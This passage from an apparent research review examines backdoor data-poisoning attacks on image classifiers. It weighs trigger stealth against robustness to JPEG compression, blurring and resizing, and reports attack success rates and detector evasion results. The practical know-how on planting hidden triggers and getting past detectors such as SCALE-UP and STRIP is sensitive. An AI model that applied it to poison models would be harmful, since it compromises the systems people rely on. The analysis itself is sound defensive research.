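7. Keep the ordinary attacks in the test. Abad and colleagues found that a defence can fail against attacks that seem too simple to trouble it. One method for filtering training data left a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-100 with a success rate of 93.8%.

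## The trade-off between stealth, robustness and attack success

The triggers that got past image processing in the last section all cost their designers something, whether access to the training process, extra poisoned images or a visible tint. There is a simple argument that this was bound to happen:

1. A stealthy trigger changes each image very little, so it must be small, faint or made of fine detail.
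2. Resizing, blurring and compression remove small, faint and fine things first.
3. A backdoor activates only if enough of the trigger reaches the network.

If this is true, an attacker can't combine stealth, robustness and a high attack success rate without giving up something else. The checkerboard trigger of Yang and colleagues is a good test of this argument. They derived it to be as easy to learn as possible for its strength and then made it coarser so it would survive blurring and compression.

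### Why the finest pattern is the easiest to learn

To compete with a picture's real content, a clean-label trigger has to stand out from the natural differences between photographs. Write an image as a list of pixel values x, the trigger as a pattern δ with values between −1 and 1, and the trigger's strength as α. The triggered image is then x + αδ. To compare clean and triggered images, take some weighted sum of the pixel values, find the squared gap between the two groups' averages, and divide it by the sum of their variances. This is the Fisher discriminant ratio. Adding the same pattern to every image moves the average but leaves the spread alone, so with the best choice of weights the ratio is

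separability = (α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images. It records how much images vary in each direction, where a direction is a pattern of pixel changes. Its inverse is large in directions where images vary little. If δ lies along a principal direction of Σ in which images have standard deviation s, the formula becomes α²|δ|²/2s². A pattern in a principal direction with a tenth of the standard deviation is therefore a hundred times as separable at the same strength.

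Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Photographs differ a lot in their broad areas of light and shade, but very little in how sharply they alternate from one pixel to the next. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with no images from which to estimate Σ, so they replace its inverse with a simple model in which neighbouring pixels tend to match. The score for a pattern g is then

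λ × (sum of (g_i − g_j)² over neighbouring pairs) + β × (sum of g_i² over all pixels)

where λ and β can be any positive numbers. No pair can add more than 4 to the first sum, and a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel gets 4 from all of them. Only the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped does as well.

They tested this prediction by training CIFAR-10 networks on different patterns, each with 20 poisoned images and a strength of 10 on the 255-step scale. The middle column below gives the share of pairs of neighbouring pixels that differ on a 32-by-32 grid, which determines the model's score for these patterns.

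| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs that differ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel checkerboard | 100% | 95.7% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 84.0% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 58.4% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 squares | 48% | 33.9% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 50% | 4.2% |

The pattern with the best score also has the highest success rate, but the other four have nearly the same score and very different success rates. How easily a network learns a pattern evidently depends on more than separability. The results for colour also suggest this. The checkerboard changes red, green and blue together, a restriction that Yang and colleagues added separately. When they computed a pattern from real CIFAR-10 statistics with that restriction, it worked on 93.5% of images. Without the restriction, the computed pattern worked on 10.2%, even though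 removing a restriction cannot lower the best possible score.

The fine checkerboard is still easy to learn. A single poisoned image among 50,000 gave a success rate of 74.4%. A network trained without poisoned images assigned only 5.2% of triggered images to the target class, so the pattern had little effect without poisoning.

### What happens when the pattern meets a filter

Fine detail is the part of an image that a classifier needs least. When Yang and colleagues removed a small block of the highest frequencies from each CIFAR-10 image, clean accuracy was 94.7%, no lower than before, but the attack success rate fell to 1.2%. Photographs vary least at the finest scale, so a faint pattern there is easy for a network to learn and easy for a defender to remove.

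To get round such filters, they doubled the width of the squares to two pixels and poisoned 100 images instead of 20, keeping the trigger strength in those images at 10 steps. In the table, the first figure in each success column is for a test-time trigger of the same strength, and the second is for one twice as strong. The Gaussian blurs all cover 3 by 3 pixels, and σ sets how much weight the neighbours get. A mean filter gives every pixel in its window equal weight.

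| Operation | Fine pattern, 20 poisoned images | Coarse pattern, 100 poisoned images | Clean accuracy, fine / coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 44.8% → 89.2% | 52.8% → 98.0% | 93.9% / 94.1% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.6% → 0.6% | 47.5% → 98.4% | 92.4% / 92.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.9% → 1.0% | 3.1% → 52.7% | 89.7% / 89.7% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 96.0% → 100% | 43.5% → 90.9% | 94.3% / 94.6% |
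| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 0.7% → 0.7% | 70.8% → 99.8% | 93.1% / 93.1% |
| Mean filter, 3 by 3 | 65.1% → 88.6% | 23.9% → 81.2% | 93.0% / 93.2% |
| Mean filter, 5 by 5 | 1.2% → 1.4% | 15.3% → 72.6% | 88.4% / 89.8% |

The blur with σ = 1 leaves less than 1% of the fine pattern's strength but 20% of the coarse one's, which fits the results well. More surprisingly, the attack with the fine pattern worked as well as ever after the weaker blur, which leaves only a third of the pattern's strength, about 3 steps. One likely reason is that blurring weakens the photograph's own fine detail by the same factor, so the pattern stands out from its surroundings as much as before. This stops helping once the pattern is so faint that rounding to whole pixel values erases it.

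The comparison between the fine and coarse patterns is flawed because the number of poisoned images also differed. Yang and colleagues did not test JPEG compression on the coarse pattern with 20 poisoned images or on the fine pattern with 100. The mean filters offer a partial check, since they weaken both patterns equally away from the picture's edges. The 3-by-3 filter reduces both to a ninth of their strength, and the fine pattern did better despite having a fifth as many poisoned images. With the 5-by-5 filter, which reduces both to 1/25, the coarse pattern did much better. Spatial frequency can't explain that reversal, so the extra poisoned images probably account for some of the coarse pattern's robustness.

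The JPEG result for the fine pattern is also odd. Rounding at quality 85 is normally too fine to erase a checkerboard of 10 steps, yet the attack failed even at double strength. A stronger trigger usually activates a backdoor that the network has learned, so perhaps the network never learned this one. That could happen if the training images were compressed too. The high clean accuracy suggests they were, because networks trained only on sharp images usually lose much more accuracy under compression. But even compressed training images should have kept most of the pattern, so it isn't clear what stopped the attack, and a defender shouldn't count on their own JPEG software having the same effect.

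Yang and colleagues did not test resizing, where the coarse pattern's advantage would depend on alignment. If software halves the image's width and height by averaging 2-by-2 blocks that line up with the squares, each square becomes one pixel at full strength. If the blocks start one pixel to the side, each covers equal amounts of light and dark, and the pattern vanishes.

They describe the choice between patterns as a trade-off between separability and robustness to preprocessing, and consider the extra poisoning moderate. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where 100 images are 0.2% of the training set, but harder to argue for larger photographs. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the coarse attack used 650 poisoned images, half of the target class, and a trigger strength of 16 steps. After JPEG compression at quality 85, it worked on 40.8% of images, and on 85.7% when the trigger was 1.5 times as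 strong.

### Small triggers and faint triggers

Pang and colleagues found a large difference between small triggers and faint ones, which the argument treats as equally fragile. They say an attacker wants the trigger to work, the triggered picture to look similar to the original, and clean accuracy to stay the same. On CIFAR-10, widening the trigger from two pixels to five raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10 points. Even with a single opaque pixel as its trigger, a *BadNets*-style attack succeeded 95.1% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by at most 5 points.

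The trigger's transparency mattered much more than its size. Most attacks' success rates dropped sharply once the trigger was more than 60% transparent. On ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a 7-by-7 patch at 80% transparency worked 11.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while an opaque 3-by-3 patch worked 90.0% of the time.

Small triggers can also survive resizing. When Pang and colleagues shrank and re-enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the *BadNets* attack's success rate fell by only 2.2 points from 93.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about 4 points. Unlike ShrinkPad, this resizing leaves the patch in its original place. The success rate of a patch trained to work in any position fell much further, by 67.8 points.

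An attacker who controls training can reduce the loss in success rate from using a faint trigger by optimising the trigger and the network together. At 90% transparency, this raised the success rate by more than 60 percentage points over a fixed trigger. In the experiment with the 7-by-7 patch on ImageNet, this kind of attack worked 96.6% of the time.

### Faint in training, strong in use

Li and colleagues warned that a backdoor may fail when the trigger at test time differs from the one in training. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that it matters whether the test trigger is stronger or weaker than the one in training. They trained networks with triggers of different strengths and tested each network at every strength. The table gives attack success rates for a square patch on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training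 images poisoned, where a rate of about 10% means the trigger had no effect.

| Opacity in training | Used at 20% | Used at 30% | Used at 50% | Used at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| 30% | 89.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 46.5% | 100% |

A network trained on the patch at 30% opacity responded to every stronger version. One trained on the solid patch did not respond to faint versions, and one trained at 20% opacity barely learned the trigger. The patch must exceed a minimum opacity to implant the backdoor, but training just above that minimum makes the trigger less visible in the training data and the backdoor more sensitive.

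This gives the attacker a margin against preprocessing. If an operation only reduced a solid patch to 30% of its contrast, a backdoor trained on the solid patch would work about 10% of the time, and one trained at 30% opacity would work about 99% of the time. The less visible training trigger is more robust here, contrary to what the argument predicts. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their backdoor trained on a checkerboard with a strength of 4 steps succeeded 37.5% of the time when triggered at the same strength and 95.9% of the time at 10 steps.

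Lin and colleagues found the same pattern across seven attacks and with real stickers and sheets of translucent pink plastic, although the physical triggers worked less often. The main exception is trigger size. On 128-pixel face photographs, a network trained on an 8-pixel patch responded to it almost every time, but a 24-pixel version worked only 34% of the time, not far above the rate expected from a trigger with no effect. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between the patches, so enlarging a trigger is not a reliable way to strengthen it.

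An attacker who can't predict how strong the trigger will be when it reaches the network can use triggers of different strengths in the poisoned images. When Lin and colleagues trained on a mixture of 100% and 10% opacity, the lowest success rate at any test opacity was 92.8%, compared with 10.6% for the best single training opacity. The weaker triggers reduced clean accuracy slightly more, but the loss stayed below 2 percentage points.

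The attacker still has to show a strong trigger at some point, and a system that inspects its inputs may detect it. SCALE-UP, the detector that brightens images to see whether their labels change, had an AUROC of 0.96 when Lin and colleagues used a full-strength trigger in both training and testing. Weakening the trigger to 70% at test time reduced the AUROC to 0.62, not much better than guessing, and the attack still worked on 91.6% of images. But a weakened trigger can withstand less blurring, so an attacker facing both a detector and a blurring filter has to compromise on trigger strength.

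### Triggers made of natural features

In a clean-image attack, the attacker changes labels but not the training images, as a dishonest worker at a labelling company might. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a variation already present in the data, usually in colour, as the trigger. They train a generative network to find such a variation within each class, then give the target class label to the images that show it most clearly. To activate the backdoor, they use the network to add a strong version of the same feature to a new image.

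Xu and colleagues use "stealth" mainly to mean that clean accuracy stays high. This is difficult for clean-image attacks because ordinary test images may also contain the trigger feature and set off the backdoor by accident. An earlier method often lost more than 8 percentage points of clean accuracy before its average success rate passed 50%. Xu and colleagues' attack worked every time and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point when they relabelled 1% of the non-target images in CIFAR-10, or about 450 images. It still worked 98.5% of the time with 45 relabelled images.

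The trigger also survived processing of the test images. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 100% of images after JPEG compression at quality 75, a 3-pixel Gaussian blur or a reduction in the number of colours. Random shifts and rotations made almost no difference, and a random colour shift reduced the success rate only to 98.4%. JPEG compression and the blur lowered clean accuracy to 77.6% and 40.7% respectively, so using them as defences would have harmed the classifier without weakening the backdoor.

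The results on CIFAR-100 were weaker. The success rate began at 96.7% and did not change under JPEG compression, but it fell to 86.1% after shifts and rotations and to 67.1% after blurring. The blurring figures are hard to compare with those for other attacks because the blur may not have been equally strong in every test. Clean accuracy after blurring stayed near 65–70% for five of the nine attacks but dropped to 25% or less for the other four, including this one.

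Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on nine older attacks, and the results help to show that fine detail makes a trigger fragile. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression cut the success rate of SSBA, a faint trigger that differs from image to image, from 99.7% to 1.7%. But the success rate of a low-frequency trigger went from 86.1% to 86.7%, and that of a pattern of smooth stripes rose from 80.4% to 89.8%. Both are patterns added to the image, like the checkerboard, but they contain little fine detail.

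One drawback of the natural-feature attack is that the relabelled pictures have the wrong labels, which a careful human checker could notice. The attacker must also be able to replace the whole picture digitally, and in the experiments the generative network received each test picture's true class. When the attacker had access to only a tenth of the training data, the success rate was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

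The next table sets the costs of these approaches on CIFAR-10 side by side.

| Trigger | Visible in training | Visible in use | Poisoned images | Access needed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine checkerboard | Up to 10 steps per pixel | Up to 10 steps | 20 | Target-class images | 94.6%, against 94.1% unpoisoned |
| Coarse checkerboard at double strength | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps | 100 | Target-class images | 92.4% after JPEG at quality 85 |
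| Patch strengthened in use | Faint patch, wrong labels | Solid patch | 2,500 | Images and labels | Under 2 points lost |
| Natural feature | Wrong labels only | Altered colours | 450 | Labels, and each test picture's class | Under 1 point lost |
| Patch optimised with the network | Only the attacker sees the data | 80% transparent patch | Attacker's choice | Whole training process | Under 3 points lost |

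The visibility columns need some caution because neither the pixel limit nor the automatic measures of stealth show what a person would notice. The fine and coarse checkerboards have the same limit of 10 steps per pixel, but the coarse one may be easier to see at the same strength because people generally notice coarse patterns more easily than very fine ones. Xu and colleagues judged their triggered pictures with seven automatic measures.

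### Hiding from people and hiding from statistics

A trigger that people can't see may be easy for a computer to detect. The checkerboard is an extreme case by its separability score, which measures how well a weighted sum of pixel values can tell triggered images from clean ones. A more separable trigger is easier to detect, provided the defender knows which pattern to look for.

Yang and colleagues tested a filter that measures how much checkerboard each picture contains and subtracts it. At the trigger's original strength, the filter reduced the attack's success rate to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and 53.3% on the ImageNet classes, with little effect on clean accuracy. Doubling the trigger's strength raised the rates to 89.2% and 84.6%.

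It is strange that the filter did not do better, because in exact arithmetic, subtracting the measured pattern would leave the same picture whether or not the trigger had been there. Some of the attack's remaining success may come from pixels that are already almost black or white. These can't take the full pattern, so the filter subtracts the wrong amount from them. A defender could use the same measurement to flag suspicious pictures instead of cleaning them, which might work better, but Yang and colleagues do not report that test.

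Detection worked poorly when defenders didn't know the trigger pattern. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual groups in the network's internal features, found none of the 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones. FREAK, a detector for high-frequency triggers, caught 49.1% of triggered test images and wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean ones.

A trigger can also be easy for one detection method to find and hard for another. Pang and colleagues compared the *BadNets* patch with the attack that optimises trigger and network together. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on the input, caught 7% of the *BadNets* images and 99% of the optimised ones at a false alarm rate of 5%, because the optimised trigger dominated the pictures mixed with it. Neural Cleanse, which inspects the network and tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, flagged the *BadNets* network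 but missed the optimised one.

The checkerboard and the natural feature also have different weaknesses. JPEG compression stopped the fine checkerboard but did not affect the natural feature. FT-SAM is a repair method that fine-tunes the network on clean images while penalising neurons with very large weights. With 2,500 clean images, it reduced the natural feature's success rate to 1.8% but left the checkerboard's at 94.8%.

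### How general the trade-off is

The trade-off holds well for faint patterns in fine detail, but not for all triggers. Natural images vary little in fine detail, which makes such patterns easy to learn but also lets a defender filter them out with little loss. Stealth doesn't always require a small change to each pixel, however. Smooth stripes, uniform colour shifts and natural features can change every pixel without making the image look suspicious. These triggers survive because they use the broad shapes and colours that the classifier needs.

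A weaker version of the trade-off may hold more generally. Where photographs already vary a lot, a trigger has to stand out from that variation, so the attacker has to use a stronger pattern, more poisoned images or false labels. The coarse checkerboard needed more poisoned images and a stronger trigger, and the natural feature needed false labels. This is only a tendency, since nobody has proved a minimum for these requirements and better attacks keep reducing them. A fair estimate of the trade-off would compare fine and coarse triggers using equal numbers of poisoned images, and would match their strength by how often people notice them instead of by the largest change to a pixel.
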